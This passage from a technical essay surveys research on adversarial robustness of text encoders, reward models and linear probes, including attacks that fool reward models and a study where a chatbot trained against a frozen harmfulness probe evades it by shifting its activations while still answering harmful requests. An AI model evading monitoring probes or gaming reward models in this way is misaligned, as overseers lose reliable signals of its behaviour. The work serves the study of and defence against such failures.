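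The attack has to be fast because training repeats it for every caption. It first tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. The researchers trained on 80,000 captions for 30 rounds. On a test of sorting news articles by topic, accuracy under one-character attacks rose from about 44% to 63% for CLIP ViT-L/14, the smallest of the three encoders in the inversion test below.

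Adversarial training without the ban on new words lowered CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with the ban lowered it only to 72.6%. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the embeddings of class names, so a text encoder that confuses names will also misclassify pictures. Without the ban, the embeddings of different class names moved closer together. If a single letter can turn one class name into another, training the encoder to ignore that letter makes it worse at telling the classes apart.

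### The inversion test

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions, to test whether the hardened encoders were easier to interpret. They computed each caption's embedding, then started from random tokens and searched for text with the same embedding. The search updates continuous vectors but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens, so it always ends in words or pieces of words.

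The table gives the cosine similarity between the two embeddings and three comparisons between the texts. Word recall is the percentage of the caption's words that appear anywhere in the result, and token recall is the same for tokens. BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, is also higher when the words are in the right order.

| Encoder | Training | Similarity | Word recall | Token recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
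| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 0.89 | 34.4 | 38.9 | 8.3 |
| | Hardened | 0.95 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 12.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Ordinary | 0.86 | 33.5 | 34.1 | 8.9 |
| | Hardened | 0.93 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 13.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Ordinary | 0.94 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 5.6 |
| | Hardened | 0.96 | 54.8 | 60.6 | 12.2 |

Hardening improved every measure on all three encoders. The search also got closer to its target on the hardened encoders, which may explain part of the gain. It probably does not explain all of it. The ordinary ViT-g/14 and the hardened ViT-H/14 reached almost the same similarity, yet the hardened encoder's results had more of the right words and more than twice the BLEU score. (This comparison is loose, because a similarity of 0.94 may not mean the same thing in two different encoders.)

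The results still fall well short of sentences. In one of the best cases, the hardened ViT-g/14 reconstructed a caption about an old Victorian bed as "a victorian style bed frame uas in a bedroom". The ordinary version gave a string of fragments that ended in "victorian bed". More typically, a caption about two women waiting at a bench beside a street became "two women wait a street while bench outside". Word recall is also a generous measure, since it ignores word order and any junk around the right words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the scrambled order may come from CLIP itself, which tends to treat a caption as a bag of words. If so, hardening cannot restore the order, because the encoder barely represents it.

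Word order matters more for interpreting a moral probe than for finding pictures of kitchens. "The cashier forgave the man who robbed her" and "The man robbed the cashier who forgave him" use nearly the same words but describe different conduct. If the optimised text were a jumble of such words, it would show that the probe responds to forgiveness and robbery, but not which act it counts as good, or whose.

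The target in this test is also much more specific than a probe's score. The search has to match the overall direction of a caption's embedding, which has hundreds of numbers, whereas a moral probe gives a single number that countless unrelated texts can raise. The inversion test is therefore closer to the metamer experiments, which look for different inputs that a network represents as the same, than to a search for the best example of a concept. It shows that hardening can make the encoder's measure of similarity between texts closer to human judgement, which would help a search for the best example but would not guarantee a readable result.

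It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on choosing the changes adversarially, because the inversion test compares the original encoders only with hardened ones, not with encoders trained on random typos. In a separate experiment, training on random typos alone raised accuracy on attacked news articles by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 for training on the full attack. For images, Feather and colleagues found that training on random changes did not make metamers more recognisable, but nobody appears to have run that control for text.

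### Training a language model's gradients

CLIP's text encoder handles short captions, but many moral probes would be built on a language model that predicts the next token. Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, asked whether aligned gradients could make such models more robust. As Ganz and colleagues did with images, they trained for aligned gradients directly instead of training against attacks.

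The first experiment used a classifier on top of a frozen language model, DistilBERT, a setup close to that of a moral probe. The classifier identified the language and star rating of product reviews. An extra loss term trained it so that the gradient for each class pointed from a review's activations toward those of a random review in that class. Under the most damaging of five attack settings, this raised accuracy from 8.9% to 25.7%. The gradients were in activation space, so nobody could read them, and the experiment did not search for text.

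The image method does not carry over to the input tokens of a language model. A single token's gradient means little without the rest of the sentence, much as one pixel does not identify a dog. The method also needs a target for every class, and a language model has as many classes as it has tokens. Gabrielli and colleagues therefore used a different target, which was the input itself. In the variant that worked best, they computed

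$$\hat{x}_i=\text{softmax}\big(W\cdot\text{LayerNorm}(e_i-\nabla_{e_i}L)\big)$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $L$ is the model's error in predicting the next tokens, and $W$ is the output layer that normally turns a vector into probabilities for the next token. The model takes a step from $e_i$ in the direction that lowers the error, and training pushes the result toward the token that was really there. This is easier than it sounds, because $e_i$ already contains the answer.

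The experiments used a very small model, with three hidden layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, trained on simple children's stories. In the inversion test, the opening of a passage was hidden and then reconstructed backwards from the gradients. The new training raised token recall from 20.9% to 22.5%, and the share of tokens in the right position from 2.4% to 2.5%. Most of the other variants did much worse than ordinary training. Some reconstructions sound like a children's story, but the procedure keeps the candidates with the lowest perplexity, and the ordinarily trained model's reconstructions were about as fluent.

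A search without that filter shows more clearly what the gradients lead to. Gabrielli and colleagues used GCG to look for strings that made the rest of a story more probable than its real opening did. The search succeeded 82.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the ordinary model, so training had made the model a little more robust. The successful strings were still meaningless, with a perplexity of about 10,900, compared with 17,300 for the ordinary model and about 44 for the real openings. In another variant GCG succeeded only 0.8% of the time, but that variant also recovered just 2.9% of the hidden tokens, so its gradients may have stopped being useful to the attack.

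These results are discouraging, but they come from one tiny model and a training method that involved no attacks. No later study appears to have tested whether adversarial training makes the gradients of a full-sized language model readable.

### Stable probes and unstable concepts

Hardening might matter less if a language model's activations already reflected a text's meaning after small edits. Some evidence comes from a study of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each one stands for a single concept. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed or added one token in a prompt to find the edit that changed these features most.

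One token was often enough to nearly double the overlap between the active features of a prompt and those of an unrelated text, or to leave only 20% to 30% of the original features active. Even replacing one word with an ordinary synonym reduced the overlap by about 30%. Linear probes on the same models were much more robust. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, business news, positive sentiment and writing about the arts, then ran each on 600 of the altered prompts. The share of cases that the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2.

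This is encouraging for moral probes, but the attacks targeted the autoencoder. A probe that withstands them may still fail when an optimiser targets it directly, as the linear heads on ordinary image networks did. The largest rise was for sentiment, where one word can turn praise into criticism, so some of the "misses" may have been correct. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, which is often untrue of moral sentences.

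Researchers could try to interpret gibberish optimised text by feeding it into a sparse autoencoder and reading off the active concepts, but because the features are unstable, those concepts might change completely with the next token swap.

### Fluency from the search

The obvious remedy for gibberish is to favour natural texts in the search, as the fluency penalty of Thompson and colleagues does. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the language model gives to a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, maximising their objective with penalty strength $\lambda$ is the same as maximising

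$$p(t)\cdot e^{\,n f(t)/\lambda}$$

The probe's score $f$ appears only in the second factor. If the score were the same for every text, the search would return the text to which the language model assigns the highest probability. That text would be readable, but the probe would have no influence on it.

In a similar experiment, Thompson and colleagues optimised text along 50 random directions, which presumably represent no particular concept, at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. They measured scores in standard deviations, with random token strings as the baseline. When they accepted texts up to three standard deviations below the best score, the results were about as fluent as natural text. A fluent paragraph from a moral probe is therefore weak evidence that the probe has learned anything, because a random direction can produce one too.

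A strong penalty may also leave little reason to optimise text instead of searching a large collection of real sentences. When Thompson and colleagues allowed only reasonably natural text, the optimised text scored similarly to, or slightly below, the best passages in 100 million tokens of ordinary text.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues argued in *BayesPrompt* (2026) that gibberish arises because researchers leave out $p(t)$. They gave a small language model the answer to a quiz question and searched for the question. GCG without a fluency term found unreadable strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did. Adding the term did not fully solve the problem when the search began from random tokens. Starting from a plausible question and sampling small edits gave the most natural results, and these made the answer only slightly less probable than the real question did.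 They did not harden the model. Fort and Whitaker had similarly used a better search to produce pictures from ordinary CLIP networks.

Fluency does not guarantee the right content either. Nando Tezoh and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that a fluency penalty produced readable prompts that bore little resemblance to the true question. The equivalent in a moral search would be a pleasant story that doesn't reflect what the probe measures.

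Some methods give the language model an even larger role. One version of the search in *ContextBench* (Graham and colleagues, 2025) finds the tokens that activate a feature most, keeps them fixed and has a second model rewrite everything around them. If the fixed tokens were "grateful" and "rescued", the second model might well write about a firefighter saving someone from a burning house. Readers would recognise a good deed, but the probe might have responded only to the two words. In attacks that replace words, readability can also come from the language model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that swaps chosen by gradient tend to be nonsensical, while swaps guided by a masked language model are much more readable and still succeed.

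Fluent text can still be informative if one compares its subject matter. Text optimised for a moral probe and text optimised for random directions under the same penalty will both read well, but if only the probe keeps producing accounts of generosity, the probe must be responsible for the difference.

Gibberish can be easier to interpret than it looks. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of them an author of the study, to judge optimised text for 60 sparse autoencoder features on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. Without the penalty, text that activated a feature more strongly tended to get higher ratings, and when it activated the feature more strongly than the best natural example, raters could nearly always see the pattern. The models had not been hardened, so some of the readability credited to adversarial training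 may instead come from a more successful search.

However, the raters saw an explanation of each feature and natural examples before they judged the text. They were checking for a known pattern, which is much easier than working out an unknown one. Someone who already believes that a probe detects goodness could find "grateful", "rescued" and "thank" among jumbled tokens and take them as confirmation, although the same words would fit a probe for gratitude or social approval.

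## Do hardened value models and probes give better results when optimised?

The nearest evidence to the moral case comes from reward models, because developers optimise against one whenever they use it to train a chatbot. A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and gives the response a score $R(x,y)$. It is usually a language model with a linear layer on top, so it resembles a linear probe whose network trains along with it. The labels are people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, and training minimises

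$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l$ is the other one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The score therefore reflects whatever makes people choose a response, which includes helpfulness and style as well as morality.

### What unhardened reward models prefer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Because the search covered every token, it could not miss the highest-scoring one. The table shows results for two models from the same developer, leaving out repeated spellings.

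| | Built on Gemma 2 (2B) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | LOVE 4.56, felicity 4.47, sonder 4.22, Wonder 4.19, HOPE 4.16 | freedom 3.36, LOVE 3.25, LIFE 3.20, CONNECTION 2.97, imagination 2.84 |
| Lowest scores | Words for violence, insults and slurs | Mostly fragments of computer code |

("Sonder" is a recent coinage for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

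Nobody had hardened these models, yet their top answers are readable and most people would approve of them. The search chose only one token, so it had little room to produce gibberish. The lowest-scoring answers are less reassuring, because both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. A moral probe could learn the same association if its examples of wrongdoing often mentioned the groups that were harmed.

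Longer answers were much worse. Christian and colleagues used a modified version of GCG, the token-swapping search, to look for high-scoring replies to "What is the best thing ever?" One of the highest-scoring replies ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, a high-scoring string included "This famous response WINS!", which is praise for the answer rather than an answer. Fort and Whitaker had to block a similar shortcut in CLIP, where writing a caption inside a picture could raise the score.

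The models also disagreed with people. Visitors to the website EloEverything had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Christian and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with each reward model's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.29 between models and people, and 0.55 between pairs of models. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models put it 320th on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The visitors were not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question, but the models' closer agreement with each other is a reason to be wary of using one reward model to check another.

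In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced some of the differences to the underlying pretrained models. They used 54 versions of the prompt and a psychological dictionary that separates words about relationships, such as "love", from words about individual achievement, such as "success". The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five relationship words and no achievement words for Gemma-based reward models, compared with 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words for Llama-based ones. Before any reward training, the Gemma and Llama models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. When the researchers trained new reward models from both families on identical preference data, the difference reappeared and persisted.

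So identical labels can produce different values on different networks. A moral probe on a frozen network is even less likely to correct such a bias, because training the probe doesn't change the network. Hardening probably wouldn't remove the bias either. Attacks expose fragile patterns, such as reliance on a typo or an odd token, and a preference for love over freedom doesn't depend on these.

### Finding failures without human labels

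*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early hardening project that relied on people to find the failures. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors wrote passages that fooled it, some of them using a tool that suggested promising edits. Training on such passages roughly doubled the time needed to fool the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Its performance on ordinary stories did not suffer. Casper and colleagues later reused the project's data for their injury experiment. With this method, a person reads every attack and can check its label, but the process is slow.

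Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the contractors with a language model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that writes whole responses. For a target reward model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$, the attacker tries to maximise

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\quad\text{while keeping}\quad R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

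where $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to an ordinary chatbot's responses to the same prompt. The attacker thus looks for responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low. A large $\lambda$ (they tried values from 8 to 12) puts most of the weight on the second model's low score.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. Four people judged about 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the response that people thought was worse.

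| Target | Synonym swaps | Ordinary training continued too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each target had a different weakness. The first gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Language models did not detect these failures reliably. On the 70-billion-parameter target, Llama 405B labelled only 24% of the attacks as successful, while people labelled 83% as successful.

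Bukharin and colleagues hardened a reward model by pairing each attack with an ordinary response and labelling the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker stopped succeeding. Adding more pairs made later results worse, possibly because the attacks resemble one another.

No person checks those labels, so the method depends on the second reward model being right. In a simulation that used a stronger model in place of human judgement, disagreement between the two reward models correlated strongly with low quality among attacks (−0.70) but hardly at all among ordinary responses (−0.05). Large disagreements are therefore useful evidence of a bad response. But if both models make the same mistake, they do not disagree, so an attack that searches for disagreement will not target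 it. Two moral probes trained on the same labels might both reward applause, and this method would not correct that error.

Adv-RM finds bad responses with high scores. A moral probe can also give a low score to a good deed described in harsh words. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches for both kinds of failure with a method called REFORM. To find good responses with low scores, REFORM starts with a language model that already follows the desired preferences. At each step, the model proposes its most probable next tokens, and REFORM picks one that lowers the reward without making the text too unnatural. One illustration is a warning that making a bomb is dangerous, with "DANGEROUS" and "BOMB" in capitals. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM trains a second language model on reversed preferences and steers it toward higher reward.

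Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with Mistral 7B on 42,537 preference pairs from Anthropic and 75,077 from the BeaverTails safety dataset. They searched for failures only in the 5% of each dataset that was easiest for the reward model (about 2,100 and 3,750 pairs), because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence training most. Random edits and edits to preselected attributes could produce bad responses with high scores but few good responses with low scores, while REFORM produced both. Retraining on the failures made the reward model significantly more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

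The labels now come from the starting language model, since whatever it writes is labelled good unless the reward model already rates it as good. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to check whether the altered responses still belonged to their class, but a moral version of the method would need people to check unusual cases.

### Robustness to edits

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* makes the most direct use of classic adversarial training on reward models. It combines training against typos, gradient-chosen token swaps, small changes to word vectors and irrelevant inserted sentences. To test a reward model, the attacker has up to 512 steps to edit a response that people rejected until it outscores the one they preferred.

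| Attack | Success before hardening | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and shuffled words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps chosen by gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps proposed by a masked language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

Hardening helped least against the swaps that keep text natural, which is a problem for anyone who plans to optimise with a fluency penalty. As with *TextGrad*, some of these successful attacks may not expose errors, because the edits can change what a response says. Training the model to give paraphrases the same score hardly improved robustness.

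It may also be possible to harden the linear layer alone. *HARVE* (2026) identifies several directions in the activations that go with known ways of gaming a reward model, such as those that separate a good answer from a matched, manipulated one. It then removes those directions from the layer's weights. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new weights are

$$w'=w-UU^{\top}w$$

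and moving the activations along any column of $U$ no longer changes the score. With $w=(3,4)$ and a single unwanted direction $(0,1)$, for example, $w'=(3,0)$. The method involves no training, and across eight reward models it improved robustness to manipulation while preserving their general ability.

This looks more promising than the image experiments, where hardening the head of an ordinary network achieved almost nothing. But the tests differ, because *HARVE* uses 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 known patterns, whereas the image attackers could search for any pattern that worked. Removing a direction also affects every property it carries, so if kind words and kind acts share a direction in the activations, the edit makes the probe less sensitive to both.

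### More training before quality falls

None of these tests optimises text at length against a hardened model. Chatbot training does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a policy, meaning the language model in training, learns to write responses with high reward while a penalty keeps it close to the original model $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result is

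$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the fluency-penalised search in the previous section, so the text can be readable whether or not $R$ is hardened. Hardening should instead change how far one can push the reward before the text stops getting better.

Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and hardened reward models. With ordinary ones, the true quality of the responses rose and then fell, although the reward kept increasing. With hardened ones, quality kept improving on the original policy for two to three times as many steps. In the simulation, peak quality was only slightly higher with hardening. The hardened reward model scored about the same as the ordinary one on RewardBench, a standard test (84.0% against 83.3%). The full procedure took three times as much computing time.

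Developers who can measure quality during training may gain little from a hardened model, because they can stop when quality peaks. A hardened model is more useful when nobody can check quality continuously. The search for what a moral probe means by "good" is such a case, because it pushes the probe's score as high as it will go.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports a similar, modest gain. Policies trained with the hardened reward models drifted less from the original model. A language model also compared responses from a policy trained with a strongly hardened reward model against those from a policy trained with an ordinary one. The policy trained with the hardened model won 45.8% of the time and lost 38.9%, or 46.5% and 42.5% with a weaker penalty on drift. The differences were statistically significant, but Adv-RM's results with Llama 405B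 are a reason not to rely on a language model's judgement alone.

Most of these failures occur in ordinary language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that reward hacking mainly exploits superficial features of meaningful text, and it studies attacks outside ordinary language separately. A policy that starts from a good language model rarely produces text outside ordinary language, while a search over tokens reaches it quickly. Success in RLHF is therefore encouraging for searches that stay within fluent text, but it gives little reason to expect readable results from unrestricted searches.

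### Probes as a training signal

Probes create an additional difficulty because the policy being trained can change the activations they read. A reward model has its own network, which the policy cannot alter.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes in two ways to make Gemma-3-1B less abusive when it replied to toxic online comments. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. The model was then trained to prefer the least toxic reply. For comparison, they also trained the model on pairs picked by a classifier that reads only the text. Before training, 23% of replies to test comments were toxic. The table also gives the AUC of two kinds of probe after training. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5.

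| What picked the pairs | Toxic replies | AUC of old probes not used in training | AUC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on the probes' choices reduced toxicity and left it easier to detect than training on the classifier's choices did. However, the test had only a single run of each method and 100 comments, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies.

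In the second method, the model trained directly on toxic comments, with a penalty for activations that a frozen probe scored as toxic. This helped much less. Toxicity rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, while newly trained probes were about as accurate as before. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the penalty lets the model evade the probe directly, because the gradient passes through the probe into the activations. A probe that only ranks finished replies passes no such gradient to the model.

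### A moving probe and a moving model

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how this evasion works and what retraining does about it. The experiments began with two chatbots that would comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B from which researchers had removed the tendency to refuse, and Mistral 7B, which never had one. A linear probe learned to recognise harm from 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses, with positive scores meaning harmful. The chatbot then wrote responses to both kinds of request, and training lowered

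$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\max\big(0,\,1+z(h_t)\big)+\beta\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

where $z(h_t)$ is the probe's score at token $t$, $\mathcal T$ is the set of response tokens, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes in the chatbot's answers to harmless instructions. The first part reaches zero when every token scores −1 or lower.

With a frozen probe it did reach zero, yet the chatbots went on giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless responses had all shifted in the same direction, across the probe's boundary. Suppose training moves every activation vector by a distance $c$ against $w$. Each score falls by $c\lVert w\rVert$, but the difference between any two texts stays the same:

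$$w\cdot\Big(h_1-c\tfrac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big)-w\cdot\Big(h_2-c\tfrac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big)=w\cdot(h_1-h_2)$$

If $w=(3,4)$ and $c=1$, a harmful response's score falls from 3 to −2 and a harmless one's falls from −1 to −6. The probe now classifies both as harmless, although it still ranks them correctly. In this simple case, changing the constant $b$ would correct the misclassification.

The study compared the frozen probe, a probe that continued training from its previous weights after every chatbot update, and a probe retrained from scratch each time. The last two columns give the AUC of a new probe trained after the experiment. On the original models, the AUC was 0.89 for Llama and 0.88 for Mistral.

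| Probe during training | Effect on harmful answers | New probe, Llama | New probe, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Largely remain | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Continuously updated | Fall substantially | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Retrained from scratch | Fall substantially | 0.90 | 0.88 |

An earlier study with a very similar design, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, found the same pattern. It matters that the probe adapts, but it makes little difference whether it keeps its old weights. The last two columns also show that harm remains readable whether the chatbot has improved or merely evaded the probe, so a new probe's success doesn't show which of the two happened.

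Retraining the probe probably works because it makes a uniform shift in the activations useless. After such a shift, the updated boundary separates the two classes again, so the chatbot can keep its loss down only by writing harmless text.

This makes repeated retraining a form of hardening. The chatbot acts as the attacker, and the penalty on changed answers limits it much as a perturbation set would. Each updated probe trains on the same 1,500 responses, as the changed network represents them. Because the texts do not change, their labels stay as accurate as they were, which is an advantage over swapping words. But the same texts and labels give the probe no new information about harm. If the original labels confuse harm with unpleasant language, every new probe can learn the same confusion.

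The updated probes turned by up to 90 degrees during training, but the angle alone doesn't show that their concept of harm changed. The network's representation of harm may have moved, with the probe following it. Or the probe may have switched to another direction that separates the same examples, as both of Reblitz-Richardson's sets of moral directions did. What a frozen probe measures can also change when the model changes, even though the probe's direction stays fixed.

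The resulting answers were less harmful but not always good. Asked how to make a bomb, one chatbot said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In the selected versions with updated probes, at most 1% of responses were explicit refusals, and a large share were disrupted text, especially from Mistral. A harmfulness probe rewards any text that isn't harmful, including gibberish. A moral probe that contrasts "wrong" only with "not clearly wrong" would have the same weakness.

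Honesty training gave more coherent results. The study trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against continuously updated probes for dishonesty, then tested whether it would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. Its answers stayed coherent and challenged false claims in the prompt. When a user asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had never existed, for example, the model insisted that the animal was real. Continuously updated probes can thus lead to recognisably better text, at least when the policy is already a capable language model and the probe measures something narrower than goodness.

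### Fresh labels for the current policy

Perhaps a value model doesn't need to withstand every attack. Developers can collect new human judgements of what the policy writes now, retrain the reward model on them, and repeat. The reward model then only has to be right about responses like those the policy currently writes. A high score for gibberish does no harm if the policy never writes any, and if the policy starts to, people will mark it down in the next round.

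Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of humans. Much smaller reward models learned from these labels and then trained the policy. Over successive rounds, the smaller reward models came closer to the labeller's preferences, and the gap between measured and true reward tended to shrink. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

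This largely supports the objection, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth, whatever the design. When each round continued from the previous policy, training often failed to recover from early mistakes. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. The simulated labeller also applied the same standard to every response, while people get tired, disagree and may miss a subtle fault. If people reward a pleasant tone in every round, more labels will train the reward model to score it highly more consistently.

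Even perfect labels on a policy's outputs would not fully show what a reward model treats as good. Suppose the policy always writes polite, conventional advice. People could correct the reward model's scores for such advice until it made no mistakes, without learning how it scores a blunt confession or an unpopular act of courage. That may be good enough for training this policy, but interpreting the reward model requires testing those other cases too, and a search for the highest-scoring text may quickly reach them.

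## Does hardening change which concept the probe picks out?

Hardening can make a probe abandon the property that decides the label and rely on one that usually accompanies it. Two features are enough to show how. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a good act and $-1$ for a bad one, and suppose the activations contain just two numbers:

- Feature $A$ records tone. It is $+1$ for warm text and $-1$ for cold text, and it matches the label 90% of the time.
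- Feature $B$ records consent. It equals $0.1y$, so its sign always matches the label, but its values are small.

The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2.

A probe with a weight of 1 on tone and 20 on consent has a margin of $1+2=3$ when tone matches the label and $-1+2=1$ when it doesn't, so it classifies every unaltered example correctly. The worst attack lowers the margin by $0.2\times(1+20)=4.2$, to −1.2 or −3.2, so the probe gets every attacked example wrong. Any linear probe that is right on all the unaltered examples has the same problem. To be right when tone doesn't match the label, it must give consent more than ten times the weight of tone, and it then depends on a feature whose sign the attacker can always reverse.

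A probe that uses tone alone is right 90% of the time with or without an attack, because a change of 0.2 cannot make $+1$ negative. Adversarial training leads to this probe because each unit of weight on consent adds 0.1 to the margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.2. Text optimised against the hardened probe would be warm, whether or not the people in it had consented.

If consent is what makes the act right, as when a surgeon operates or a neighbour borrows a car, hardening has made the probe worse. But suppose $A$ records consent and $B$ records whether the sentence ends with a full stop. The workers who wrote all the items labelled "good" always typed one, the other group never did, and a tenth of the labels are mistakes. This case is mathematically identical to the first, but here hardening has removed an artefact and kept what matters.

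The size of the attack also matters. With a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.2, a probe that uses only $B$ classifies every example correctly, attacked or not. The switch becomes possible once the limit passes 0.1, the size of $B$. Changing the norm makes less difference here. Under an L2 limit of 0.2, the hardened probe gives $B$ a little over half the weight it gives $A$, but $B$'s values are so small that $A$ still determines every classification.

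### Excessive invariance

In the first version of the example, the attacker moves $B$ from 0.1 to −0.1, which turns an act with consent into one without. Adversarial training still keeps the label "good", so if consent is what matters, the probe is trained on a wrong label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this problem in image classifiers. They assume a labelling oracle $\mathcal O$ that gives the true label of any input, and in practice they use a panel of people. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ that it labels correctly, an altered input $x^*$ within distance $\varepsilon$ can expose two opposite faults:

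$$\text{sensitivity:}\quad f(x^*)\neq f(x),\quad \mathcal O(x^*)=\mathcal O(x)$$

$$\text{invariance:}\quad f(x^*)=f(x),\quad \mathcal O(x^*)\neq\mathcal O(x)$$

The first is the usual adversarial example. In the second, the right answer changes but the classifier's answer does not. The altered input must still be something people can label, so turning a digit into a blur does not count. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true label. A classifier that keeps its answer for every change up to some $\varepsilon$ larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must have the second fault. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to everything, so that no attack can change its answer and it misses every real difference.

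Jacobsen and colleagues also show that one blind spot can produce both faults. They consider points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that estimates each point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates. It is almost perfect on test data. But if an attacker moves a point around the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ten ignored coordinates, the classifier wrongly assigns it to the inner sphere. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding length in those coordinates, which doesn't change the classifier's estimate. Moving a point around the inner sphere never causes an error, so a test that used only inner points and label-preserving changes would reveal no errors. Similarly, a moral probe that ignored consent would pass any test that didn't vary consent.

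### A guarantee for the wrong label

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, because no other image dataset had classifiers that withstood large changes. To alter a 1, for example, their algorithm searches for a different digit, such as a 7 or a 4, that closely matches it after a small rotation, shift or resizing. It then moves the pixels of the 1 toward that digit as far as the limit on changes allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

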